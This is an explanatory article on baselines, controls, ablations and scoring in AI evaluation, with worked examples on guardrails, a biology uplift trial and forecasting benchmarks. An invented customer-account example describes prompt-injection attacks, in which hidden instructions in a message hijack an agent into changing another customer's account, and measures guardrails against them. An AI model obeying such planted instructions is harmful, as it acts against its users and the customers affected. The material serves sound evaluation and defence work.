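# Baselines and controls in AI evaluation: naive, standalone and guarded configurations, and how to test the difference

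## What a baseline is, and what a score cannot show without one

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does under stated conditions. The evaluator gives the system a set of items (questions to answer, programs to repair, simulated attacks to withstand), marks each result by a fixed rule, and usually averages the marks into a single score. A baseline is a reference result to compare that score with. A score of 70% might be remarkable on items that most systems fail, but on a yes/no test where 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" also scores 70%. In medicine and psychology, "baseline" often means what researchers measure in each participant before a treatment begins.

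A score belongs to a configuration, which is the complete set-up of model, prompt, tools, surrounding program and any safeguards. The program that gives a language model tools, memory and repeated turns is called a scaffold, or harness, and a model that takes actions over several steps inside one is an agent. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block or correct its inputs, actions or outputs. The score also depends on the test conditions. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes a reported score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the system, B the benchmark with its items and metric, Π the evaluation protocol, T the procedure for selecting and tuning the model, and C the resources it may use. The paper is about image processing, but the notation applies here too. Two published scores that look comparable may differ in Π, T or C, and many reports leave these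 out.

A control is stricter than a baseline because it must match the tested system in everything except the one thing the claim is about. A competitor's published score can serve as a baseline, but it is rarely a control, because the model, the prompt and the time allowed may all differ. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives an example of a controlled experiment. It runs the same AI agent on a data-analysis item in its original form, then with the data withdrawn, then with the data flipped to support the opposite answer. Only the evidence changes, so the runs show whether the agent's answer follows it. The paper reports that ordinary benchmark scores and AI judges do not test whether an agent responds to new evidence.

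When both configurations run on the same items and the evaluator compares them item by item, the result is a paired comparison.

### Three comparisons and their questions

A hypothetical evaluation might compare four configurations: a coin flip, a language model called on its own, the same model working as an agent inside a scaffold, and that agent with a guardrail added. Each comparison between neighbouring configurations tests something different.

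Comparing the model with the coin flip shows whether the task needs any skill. The coin is a naive baseline, meaning a rule that requires no ability at the task. Other naive baselines include always giving the same answer and doing nothing, which graders sometimes reward. The coin is a weak control because it shares only the items and the marking with the model. Beating it shows that the model contributes something, but doesn't identify what the model contributes.

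Comparing the agent with the standalone model shows whether the scaffold adds anything. Both use the same model, so a claim about better tools or planning depends on the difference between their scores.

The last comparison, between the guarded agent and the unguarded one, tests whether the guardrail changes anything. For the unguarded agent, the evaluator removes the external check but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. If the unguarded agent already refuses nine attacks in ten, the evaluator can credit the guardrail only with its effect on the remaining tenth.

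### Why the difference carries the finding

A score mixes what the component under test contributes with several things that have nothing to do with it: how hard the items are, how generous the marking is, how much the underlying model already knows, and luck. Suppose the claim is that a scaffold helps. For item *i*, write the standalone model's score as

$$y_i(0) = m_i + \varepsilon_{i0}$$

and the agent's score as

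$$y_i(1) = m_i + \tau_i + \varepsilon_{i1}.$$

The term *m* is the shared part: the item's difficulty, the marking and the model's own ability. The term τ is the effect of the scaffold on that item. The ε terms stand for the luck of a single run, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same configuration can pass an item once and fail it an hour later. Subtracting gives

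$$y_i(1) - y_i(0) = \tau_i + (\varepsilon_{i1} - \varepsilon_{i0}),$$

and the shared part has dropped out. If, with invented numbers, the agent scores 71% and the standalone model 64%, the estimate of the scaffold's effect is 7 points. Nobody has to work out how much of the 64% came from easy items and how much from a good model.

Luck does not cancel in this way, because it varies independently from run to run. It only averages out as the number of items grows, and a significance test checks whether the remaining gap is larger than luck would readily produce. Pairing also makes this test more sensitive. Let σ² be the variance of the luck in one run and ω² the variance of the shared part from item to item, and suppose the scaffold has the same effect on every item. With *n* items, the mean difference has variance 2σ²/*n* if both configurations are run on the same items, and 2(σ² + ω²)/*n*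 if each is run on its own random sample. On a benchmark that mixes trivial items with nearly impossible ones, ω² can be much larger than σ².

Lenient marking cancels only in part. Suppose the grader passes every correct answer and also passes a wrong one with probability *g*. A configuration that is right with probability *p* then scores *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*, and the gap between two configurations is

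$$(1-g)(p_1 - p_0).$$

When *g* is one half, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 10. If a grader passes everything, it shows no gap, however much the configurations differ. This extreme does occur. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of flaws in agent benchmarks, includes a case from WildClawBench in which an empty submission received credit, and the score awarded was 1.00 higher than the intended ability supported.

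Even when the marking is sound, scores near either end of the scale can also understate the difference between two configurations. A scaffold cannot add 10 points to a model that already scores 97%, and two configurations that both fail almost every item will have similar scores however much they differ. A small difference in scores near 3% or 97% is therefore poor evidence that the effect is small.

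The additive model also assumes that τ depends only on the component, which fails when one component's effect depends on another. A hypothetical search tool might lift a strong model from 60% to 75%, but a weaker model that writes bad queries from 40% to only 41%. The tool then has no single effect. Measuring the dependence requires testing each model with and without the tool and subtracting one gain from the other, here 15 − 1 = 14 points. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) draws a parallel with wind tunnels, where engineers compare two airfoils under matched flow and mounting. Fixing the harness similarly makes the model's contribution measurable, but only for that harness and environment.

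Finally, subtracting the baseline score fails when the two configurations differ in something they were assumed to share. If an agent with web access finds the published answer to a test question that the standalone model cannot look up, the gap between their scores measures access to the answers. In the same audit, rerunning a set of Frontier Science tasks without the source of the answers lowered the score by 0.447. An evaluator who had compared the original agent with a model that lacked web access would have attributed much of that difference to the scaffold.

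### A trial of language models in the laboratory

The comparison can also be between what people can do with different tools. Many claims about dangerous AI take this form, such as the claim that a novice with a language model can do harm that the same novice could not do with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable, so the control is a user with only conventional tools.

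Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that together model the route from a genetic sequence to a virus. They used a harmless virus and received no protocols or technical help. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing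 the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

A paired comparison was impossible because nobody can learn to grow cells for the first time twice. Random assignment instead makes the groups alike on average. It protects the comparison only while the groups stay separate, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned model use in the control group and model updates during the study among the things that can undermine it. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's devices and network. Four of the 76 control participants still reported some use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The study allowed model updates. Participants in the model group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those were released in August, so the treatment was access to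 current frontier models rather than to any one of them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

A reader who saw only the 5.2% and assumed that untrained people cannot do this work at all would have credited the models with all four successes, and might have reported that AI had brought one novice in twenty through the core steps of making a virus. A better-informed reader could have made the opposite mistake. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecast for the internet-only group was 12%, and among virologists it was 30%. If the baseline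 were 12%, a result of 5.2% would suggest that the models got in the way. Depending on the baseline they assumed, readers could conclude from the same 5.2% that the models were dangerous, that they harmed learning, or that they made no detectable difference, and only the control group showed which baseline was right.

Without a baseline, a high score can also overstate how much models help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet baseline. The 13.6-point difference may well be real (P = 0.059), but it is about a fifth of the 68.8% success rate.

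None of this shows that the models had no effect. The trial had only nine successes in total, and success rates were close to zero, whereas its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that participants with models succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, and the analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because it was chosen after seeing the data. Partial progress, which a pass/fail mark on the whole sequence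 doesn't measure, also favoured the models. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The result is also specific to the mid-2025 models the participants used. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that those models frequently gave wrong advice; models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice might still not produce more successes at the bench, because such trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, as one of the trial's senior authors wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The setting matters at least as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on biology tasks done at a computer, and the model users clearly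 outperformed the internet-only controls.

### The case for absolute levels

A serious objection to putting so much weight on differences is that people deciding whether to deploy a system must accept its total risk, which can still be large after being halved. If a hypothetical guardrail cut the share of successful attacks from 60% to 30%, it would clearly have an effect, but the agent would still be unfit to hold a company's passwords.

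The objection is strongest in debates over AI companies' safety policies, where the difference from a baseline is called marginal risk. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a policy which leaves everyone with unacceptable risks is unacceptable, however little risk each developer adds. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they warn that small increases could accumulate unnoticed. They found at least six companies whose safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, every new model can appear to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

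Forecasters also respond to the level of success in a trial. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 under different hypothetical trial results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of participants completed the core tasks and 1.3% if half of them did.

So the level has to inform the decision, but it cannot identify the cause. If 30% of attacks succeed against a guarded agent, the guardrail may be useful, or it may be useless and the attackers weak. A company deciding whether to keep paying for the guardrail needs to know which. In some settings, nobody can establish the level. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems that replace an existing process, starts from the observation that many organisations have never recorded which of their past decisions were right. These organisations can still compare the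 new system with the old one. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the absolute risk reliably.

An evaluation should report both scores, the difference between them, and the uncertainty in that difference. "The guardrail halved successful attacks" could describe a fall from 60% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a reader who has only the ratio can't tell which. The biology trial did this, and its control group result was also useful in itself. How many novices could do the work without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and future trials can now use 6.6% as a starting estimate.

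## From a claim to the configurations that test it

The biology trial gave its control group the internet because its claim was about what language models add to the internet. A claim about what they add to textbooks would have needed a different control group. Choosing a comparison therefore starts with the claim, which the evaluator should write in the form "X causes a difference in Y". "The guardrail lowers the share of attacks that succeed against our support agent" fits this form and identifies the guardrail as the component to switch off. "Our support agent is safe" doesn't fit, because it has no X. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also writing down the mechanism, from the feature under test through each intermediate step to the outcome. The evaluator can then look for possible causes other than X at each step.

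The next step is to list rival explanations for a good score. If few attacks succeed against a guarded agent, the guardrail may be working, but the attacks may also be weak, the model may be refusing them on its own, or the agent may be incapable of doing what the attacker wants. For each rival explanation, the evaluator picks a configuration that would score equally well if that explanation were right. Weak attacks would also fail against an agent without the guardrail, so if the attacks succeed against that agent but fail against the guarded one, they were not weak. The evaluator also needs to measure performance on ordinary tasks, because an incapable agent would fail those too.

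| Claim | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Passing takes no skill | A coin flip, a constant answer or doing nothing, with the same grader |
| The scaffold helps the model | The model would do as well alone | The standalone model, with an equal budget |
| This component helps the agent | The prompt changed too, or another component already does the work | The same agent and wording with only that component off, then with the suspected substitute off as well |
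| The guardrail stops attacks | The attacks are weak, or the model refuses them itself | The unguarded agent, facing the same attacks |
| The task needs this new method | A simpler method does as well | A simple, properly tuned method with the same training data |
| The update improved the product | The items, grader or settings changed between the two runs | The old version, rerun now on the same items with the same grader |

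A control fails if it differs from the tested configuration in anything besides the factor being tested, which can easily happen by accident. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write prediction programs for tasks from published scientific studies, and tested on nine tasks whether more computing time produced better programs. On a scale where 0 is a trivial guess and 1 is the published deep-learning result, single attempts averaged 0.88 and five-hour sessions 0.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published scores were blacked out in the documentation for the single attempts, but the documentation for the five-hour sessions stated most of them. Ellington and colleagues concede that the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of compute.

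Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) handled a similar problem more carefully in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*. They wanted to know which tools help their agent translate theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They kept the instructions identical and changed only the block of the prompt that lists the available tools, because rewriting the instructions for each set of tools would have mixed the effect of the tools with the effect of the wording.

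### Fixing the comparison before the run

Before running anything, the evaluator fixes the items, the grader, the metric and one primary comparison. An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, so an evaluator can easily try many set-ups and keep the one that shows the hoped-for difference, sometimes without noticing. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated how far this can go, using an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, including the rule for discarding outliers. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported that language models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

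The remedy is preregistration, a public commitment to the plan before data collection. Vaccaro's template includes the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full prompt word for word, the limit on retries, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. The plan should also give the version and prompt of any language model used for grading, and state whether the evaluator will exclude refused or malformed answers, retry them or count them as failures. Evaluators can try out prompts beforehand, but the plan should disclose how many versions they tried, since they may have chosen the final prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Unplanned analyses are allowed if the report labels them as exploratory.

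*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that, before the run, evaluators check the items and scoring code and record how they expect the system to perform against the baseline. Readers also need a way to verify that the plan was written beforehand. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which compares AI scores for scientific manuscripts with peer-review decisions, uses the time its plan reached a public repository as evidence, because anyone can forge the date that an author's computer attaches to a saved change.

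Every configuration then runs on the same items, with the same grader. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, compared 16 versions of a system that answers questions about long documents, with Claude Opus 4.6 marking the answers from 1 to 5. The average scores ran from 3.60 to 4.35, a spread of 0.75. When a second model, gpt-6-sol, marked the same answers, its scores were 0.85 points lower on average. A roughly constant shift like this cancels if one grader marks everything, but a team that changed graders between the old version and the new one could have seen a larger apparent improvement from that change than from all of the system's features together.

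Running configurations on different items causes a similar problem. In the leaderboard data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses, most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. A high score may then reflect a good scaffold or an easy benchmark, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

### An invented example with four configurations

In this example, the company and all the numbers are invented. The company has built an agent that manages customer accounts, and it tests four configurations on the same 200 ordinary tasks and 200 attack episodes. In a typical attack, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to change someone else's account. The naive baseline is an agent that does nothing, instead of the coin flip.

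| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Standalone model | 82 of 200 (41%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Unguarded agent | 136 of 200 (68%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Guarded agent | 124 of 200 (62%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

The standalone model completes 21 points more tasks than the do-nothing agent, so the tasks require some ability, although a fifth of them count as completed when the agent does nothing. The scaffold raises task success by 27 points and attack success by 26, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can use the same tools to change an account. The guardrail lowers attack success by 24 points and task success by 6. Those 6 points are 12 tasks, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

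A company choosing between the guarded agent and the bare model would instead subtract the bare model's row from the guarded agent's. The guarded agent has 21 points more task success and 2 points more attack success. This is the right difference for that decision, but it combines the effects of the scaffold and the guardrail.

The do-nothing agent has the best safety score of the four, since no attack can succeed against an agent that never acts. An evaluator whose plan named only attack success as a metric would have to recommend it. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *MAS-Guard* by considering only guardrails that keep task success at or above the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval, then looking for the lowest attack success among them. In the invented example, that interval runs from about 61% to 74%, so the do-nothing agent falls below this range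 and the guarded agent, with 62% task success, narrowly qualifies.

A weakness of the rule is that it becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller. With 50 tasks instead of 200, the interval around the same 68% would start at 54%, and a guardrail that lowered the score by 13 points could pass. A fixed allowance, such as a loss of at most 5 points, stays equally strict whatever the size of the test. It would have rejected this guardrail, at least on the observed scores.

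How the evaluator counts interrupted tasks also affects the result. If the guardrail wrongly stopped 12 of the 200 ordinary tasks and the evaluator counts them as failures, the guarded agent scores 124 out of 200, or 62%. Excluding them gives 124 out of 188, or 66%, and shrinks the drop attributed to the guardrail from 6 points to 2. Someone could defend the exclusion afterwards by arguing that the agent never got to finish those tasks, but the customers would still be waiting for help. The evaluator should therefore plan to count them as failures.

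### One removal at a time, or every combination

An ablation reruns a system with one component removed. The reduced system is a control for the claim that the component helps when the rest of the system is in place. *YouRA* (2026) tests a research agent this way, removing four components in turn and comparing each reduced version with the full one on 30 matched pairs (ten tasks with each of three models). Each removal lowered the score significantly, even after correction for multiple tests. The four drops did not differ reliably from one another, so it is unclear from these data which component mattered most.

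Ablations mislead when one component can do another's work. Suppose the invented guardrail consists of two checks. One scans incoming messages for hidden instructions, and the other inspects each action before the agent carries it out. Attack success in the four possible combinations is:

| | Message scan off | Message scan on |
|---|---|---|
| **Action check off** | 30% | 7% |
| **Action check on** | 7% | 6% |

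Removing the message scan from the complete guardrail raises attack success from 6% to 7%, or two more attacks in 200. Removing the action check has the same effect. Removing both brings attack success back to 30%, so an engineer who tested only the single removals could wrongly conclude that neither component is useful.

A full factorial design tests every combination of components on and off, so it includes the cell that the two ablations leave out. Write *y* with two subscripts for attack success, the first for the message scan and the second for the action check, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The interaction is the scan's effect with the action check on, minus its effect with the action check off:

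$$(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00}) = (6-7)-(7-30) = 22$$

The scan lowers attack success by 23 points when used alone and by 1 point when used with the action check. Its main effect, the average over both settings, is a 12-point reduction, which is far from its effect in either setting.

Kachuee and colleagues found something close to this in a real guardrail with three parts. A-Guard inspects events inside each agent, semantic checks examine the content of messages, and deterministic checks enforce fixed rules about such things as message routes and formats. On AgentLeak, a benchmark of leaks of sensitive information, attack success was 5.0% both with all three parts and without A-Guard, yet A-Guard alone cut it from 23.1% to 10.2%. The AgentLeak ablation would also have been a poor reason to drop A-Guard, since removing it raised attack success over all six benchmarks from 4.8% to 22.0%.

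Adding the deterministic checks, by contrast, changed overall attack success by less than 1 point, whichever of the other two parts were on. Showing this required testing every combination, because a single ablation cannot distinguish a part that does little against any of these attacks from one that another part can replace.

The tools in the Lean study overlap too. Removing the search tool from the complete agent lowered the share of faithful translations by only 1.75 percentage points, whereas adding it to a model with no tools raised the share by 13.25. Feedback from the Lean compiler, the program that checks the code, apparently supplies much of the same information as search. Some of the 13.25-point gain may also come from the scaffold's repeated turns, because Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues ran the no-tools configuration as a single call. Measuring only accuracy would have missed another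 benefit of search. With feedback available and no drafting tool, search barely changed accuracy but cut calls to the compiler from 1,496 to 1,050.

Redundancy also occurs inside models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eleven attention heads, small processing units that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete a sentence with the right name. Switching off the three main heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.28. Switching off all eleven, including the backups, reduced it by 1.30, while the effects of switching off each head separately add up to only 0.67.

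Easy tests can also hide the value of components. In an ablation of fifteen memory components, *ZenBrain* (2026) found that most seemed to contribute nothing under moderate load but proved necessary under stress. The paper conjectures that this holds for redundant systems generally, but its evidence comes from a single simulation. Repeating an ablation on the hardest items takes little extra work and can reveal whether easier items hid a component's value.

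Components can also interfere with each other. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. On questions that require several facts, an agent using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. The best of many combinations tends to score well partly by luck, but the gap was still narrowly significant (p = 0.046) when Liu excluded the repetition that had first revealed it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the gap disappeared, and configurations with one to five components scored within a quarter of a point of each other. Results about which components help may therefore not apply to a stronger model.

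Factorial designs get large because each added component doubles the number of configurations. Interactions are also harder to establish than main effects. In Chong's study, retrieval guided by a table of contents improved answers by 0.30 points without a final completeness check, but by only 0.06 with it. This was the only one of eleven interactions whose confidence interval excluded zero, and it shrank when other models did the grading. Chong treats the evidence that the two components' benefits overlap as suggestive.

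An evaluator can run fewer configurations by testing only a chosen half of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components with eight configurations instead of sixteen, selected so that overlap between two components cannot distort the main effect of any one. However, if two of the four components overlap, an evaluator cannot tell from these eight runs whether the overlap is between those two or the other two. An evaluator who suspects that a particular pair overlaps does better to remove each of the two separately and then both together.

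### When a safeguard cannot be switched off

Outside evaluators can often test a commercial assistant only as a whole, with the model, the company's hidden instructions and the safeguards combined. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards can then hide what the model can do. They describe two forms of access that would supply the missing control. The company can provide a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, or disable the classifiers, the separate programs that screen for harmful content. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

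Disabling a classifier doesn't change the model, so it gives a clean control for that classifier. A helpful-only model is a less clean control for refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers may train a model for usefulness and refusal at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without refusals, so they have to make one separately. That version may differ from the product in more than its willingness to answer.

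Without either kind of access, the evaluator can still report how often attacks succeeded against the product, such as 6% of a given set of 200 attacks on given dates. That may be enough for a customer who will use the product exactly as sold, but it doesn't justify attributing that rate to the guardrail. A comparison with a competitor's product supports a claim about the two products as wholes.

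Testing before and after the company announces a new safeguard does not isolate the safeguard's effect, because much else may have changed in the meantime. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists changes to the model's weights, the content of the company's standing instructions, and the routing of requests among the things outsiders cannot observe in closed products. Without access to the old version, an evaluator can report that attack success fell after the announcement but cannot attribute the fall to the safeguard.

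Sometimes the product's behaviour sets an upper limit on the guardrail's effect. For example, a product might display a notice when its guardrail steps in, and the notice might appear in 40 of 200 attacks. If the guardrail never acts without showing the notice, it prevented at most 40 successes, which would lower the attack success rate by 20 percentage points. It may have prevented far fewer, because some of those attacks would have failed anyway.

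An evaluator who cannot remove a product's built-in safeguards can also change the claim to one that has a control. They can add their own guardrail and compare the product with and without it, alternating between the two configurations so that an unannounced update affects both about equally. The result measures what the extra guardrail contributes beyond the built-in safeguards, which is what a customer thinking of buying one needs to know.

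## Coin-flip, base-rate and do-nothing baselines

The do-nothing agent was the cheapest of the invented company's four configurations to test. In many evaluations, there is no need to run a naive baseline because simple arithmetic gives its expected score. That score depends on the metric and on how much information about the outcomes the baseline uses, so a system can beat one naive baseline by a wide margin and lose to another.

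### Chance levels for accuracy

A guesser who picks at random among *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, whichever option is correct. Expected accuracy is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on four-option questions. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/*k* over all items. For example, it is 35% on a test where half the questions have two options and half have five.

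A guesser can often do better by always naming the commonest class, which is the correct answer that occurs most often. This scores that answer's share of the items, and no other rule that ignores the items can score higher on average. Suppose answer *j* is correct for a share $c_j$ of the items, and the rule names it with probability $q_j$. Its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_j q_j c_j \le \max_j c_j,$$

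because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", for example, saying "yes" to a random 70% of the items scores only 58%, 12 points less than always saying "yes".

Recent models can still fall far short of this baseline. In *Evaluation of Aesthetic Outcomes Following Botulinum Toxin Treatment*, four models judged how many regions of a patient's face had improved. Always giving the most common count would have scored 87.0%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37.4% and the worst, Grok 4.1, scored 5.2%. These results are consistent with the models' general tendency to overestimate improvement. With three regions there are four possible counts, so random guessing would score 25%. An evaluator who compared the models only with random guessing might have credited Gemini with some skill.

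When one class is rare, a system can be useful even if it is less accurate than a baseline that always predicts the most common class. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A program that never diagnoses it is 99% accurate. A screening tool that finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 50 healthy people is only 94.8% accurate, but a doctor would much rather have the tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, reflects this preference. The tool scores 87%, while the program that never diagnoses the disease scores 50%, the chance level for two classes.

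Guessers also have lucky and unlucky days. Over *n* items, with probability *p* of being right on each, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 100 four-option questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score between roughly 17% and 33%. A score of 30% is therefore weak evidence of ability, since a guesser gets 30 or more right about 15% of the time and 34 or more about 3% of the time. On 1,000 questions the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points, and 30% would be strong evidence of some ability.

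The same calculation can expose mistakes in the evaluation. Guessing would almost never produce a score of 10% on the 100 questions, which is about 3.5 standard deviations below chance. A systematic error, such as an answer key shifted by one row, is a more likely cause.

### Three Brier scores for a forecaster who knows nothing

Accuracy loses information when a system states probabilities. Forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as "yes", although the second is far more confident. The Brier score keeps the difference. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

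$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The expected score of a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can depend on which uninformed forecast they make.

Always saying 50% gives 0.5² = 0.25 on every question, whatever happens.

Picking each probability at random, evenly between 0 and 1, gives an expected score of 1/3. If the event happens, the expected squared gap is

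$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3},$$

and if it doesn't happen, the integral of *p*² is also 1/3.

Always stating the base rate *b* costs (1 − *b*)² on the share *b* of questions where the event happens and *b*² on the rest. The total is

$$b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b).$$

Always forecasting the base rate *b* gives an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when *b* is one half and lower for every other value. For events that happen 10% of the time, it is 0.09. A system that scores 0.10 on such events does much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but slightly worse than always forecasting 10%.

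Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, their design for a benchmark of forecasting agents, prove an identity that connects the three values. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the penalty for stating anything other than *q*, and the second is unavoidable, which is why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. On a set of questions with base rate *b*, always saying 50% adds a penalty of (0.5 − *b*)² to *b*(1 − *b*), for a total of 0.25. Uniformly random probabilities also add their variance of 1/12, which raises the total to 1/3.

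A forecaster could also toss a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, which scores 0.5 on average. This makes "better than a coin flip" ambiguous for forecasts, so a report should give the intended score, which is usually 0.25.

To express a result relative to any of these baselines, evaluators use a skill score, which comes from weather forecasting:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{system's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}.$$

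A perfect system has a skill of 100%, one that matches the baseline has 0%, and one that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. The formula also works for accuracy if the error is the share of wrong answers. A model that gets 70% of four-option questions right has a skill of 1 − 0.30/0.75 = 60% against random guessing.

### Six models on Polymarket questions

The conclusion of *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) depends on the choice of baseline. The paper's benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, uses 3,000 yes/no questions with known outcomes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The questions cover nine areas, including sport, weather and geopolitics. Six models gave a probability for each question from its text alone, without searching for news or seeing the market's price.

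About half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and the other half on or after 30 June 2025. Li and colleagues call the second half "post-cutoff" because the outcomes came too late to appear in the models' training data. On those questions the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of 0.216, so about 32% of them resolved one way and 68% the other. The skill scores below are calculated from the published Brier scores.

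| Model | Brier score | Skill against always saying 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

Qwen 7B, the smallest model, beats the coin flip but loses to the base rate. The 95% confidence interval for its score, 0.222 to 0.246, excludes both baselines' scores, so chance would not readily explain either difference. An evaluator who used only the coin flip would have reported that all six models can forecast. The four Claude models have a modest advantage over the base rate, and Qwen 32B has no reliable one. Sonnet 4.5's skill is 26% when measured against the coin flip and 14% against the base rate.

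It may seem odd that a language model, which knows a good deal about the world, can do worse than a constant. A standard breakdown of the Brier score, the Murphy decomposition, explains how. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities and computes

$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + b(1-b).$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast probability in each group of forecasts and how often the events in that group happen, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's event frequency and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A model beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error. Qwen 7B may well distinguish likely from unlikely events to some degree, but its probabilities are so badly calibrated that its reliability error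 exceeds its resolution.

Li and colleagues publish the full breakdown for Claude Opus. On the later questions, its reliability error is 0.012 and its resolution is 0.034, so it beats the base rate by 0.022, or 10% skill. With the same resolution and perfect calibration, its skill would have been 16%.

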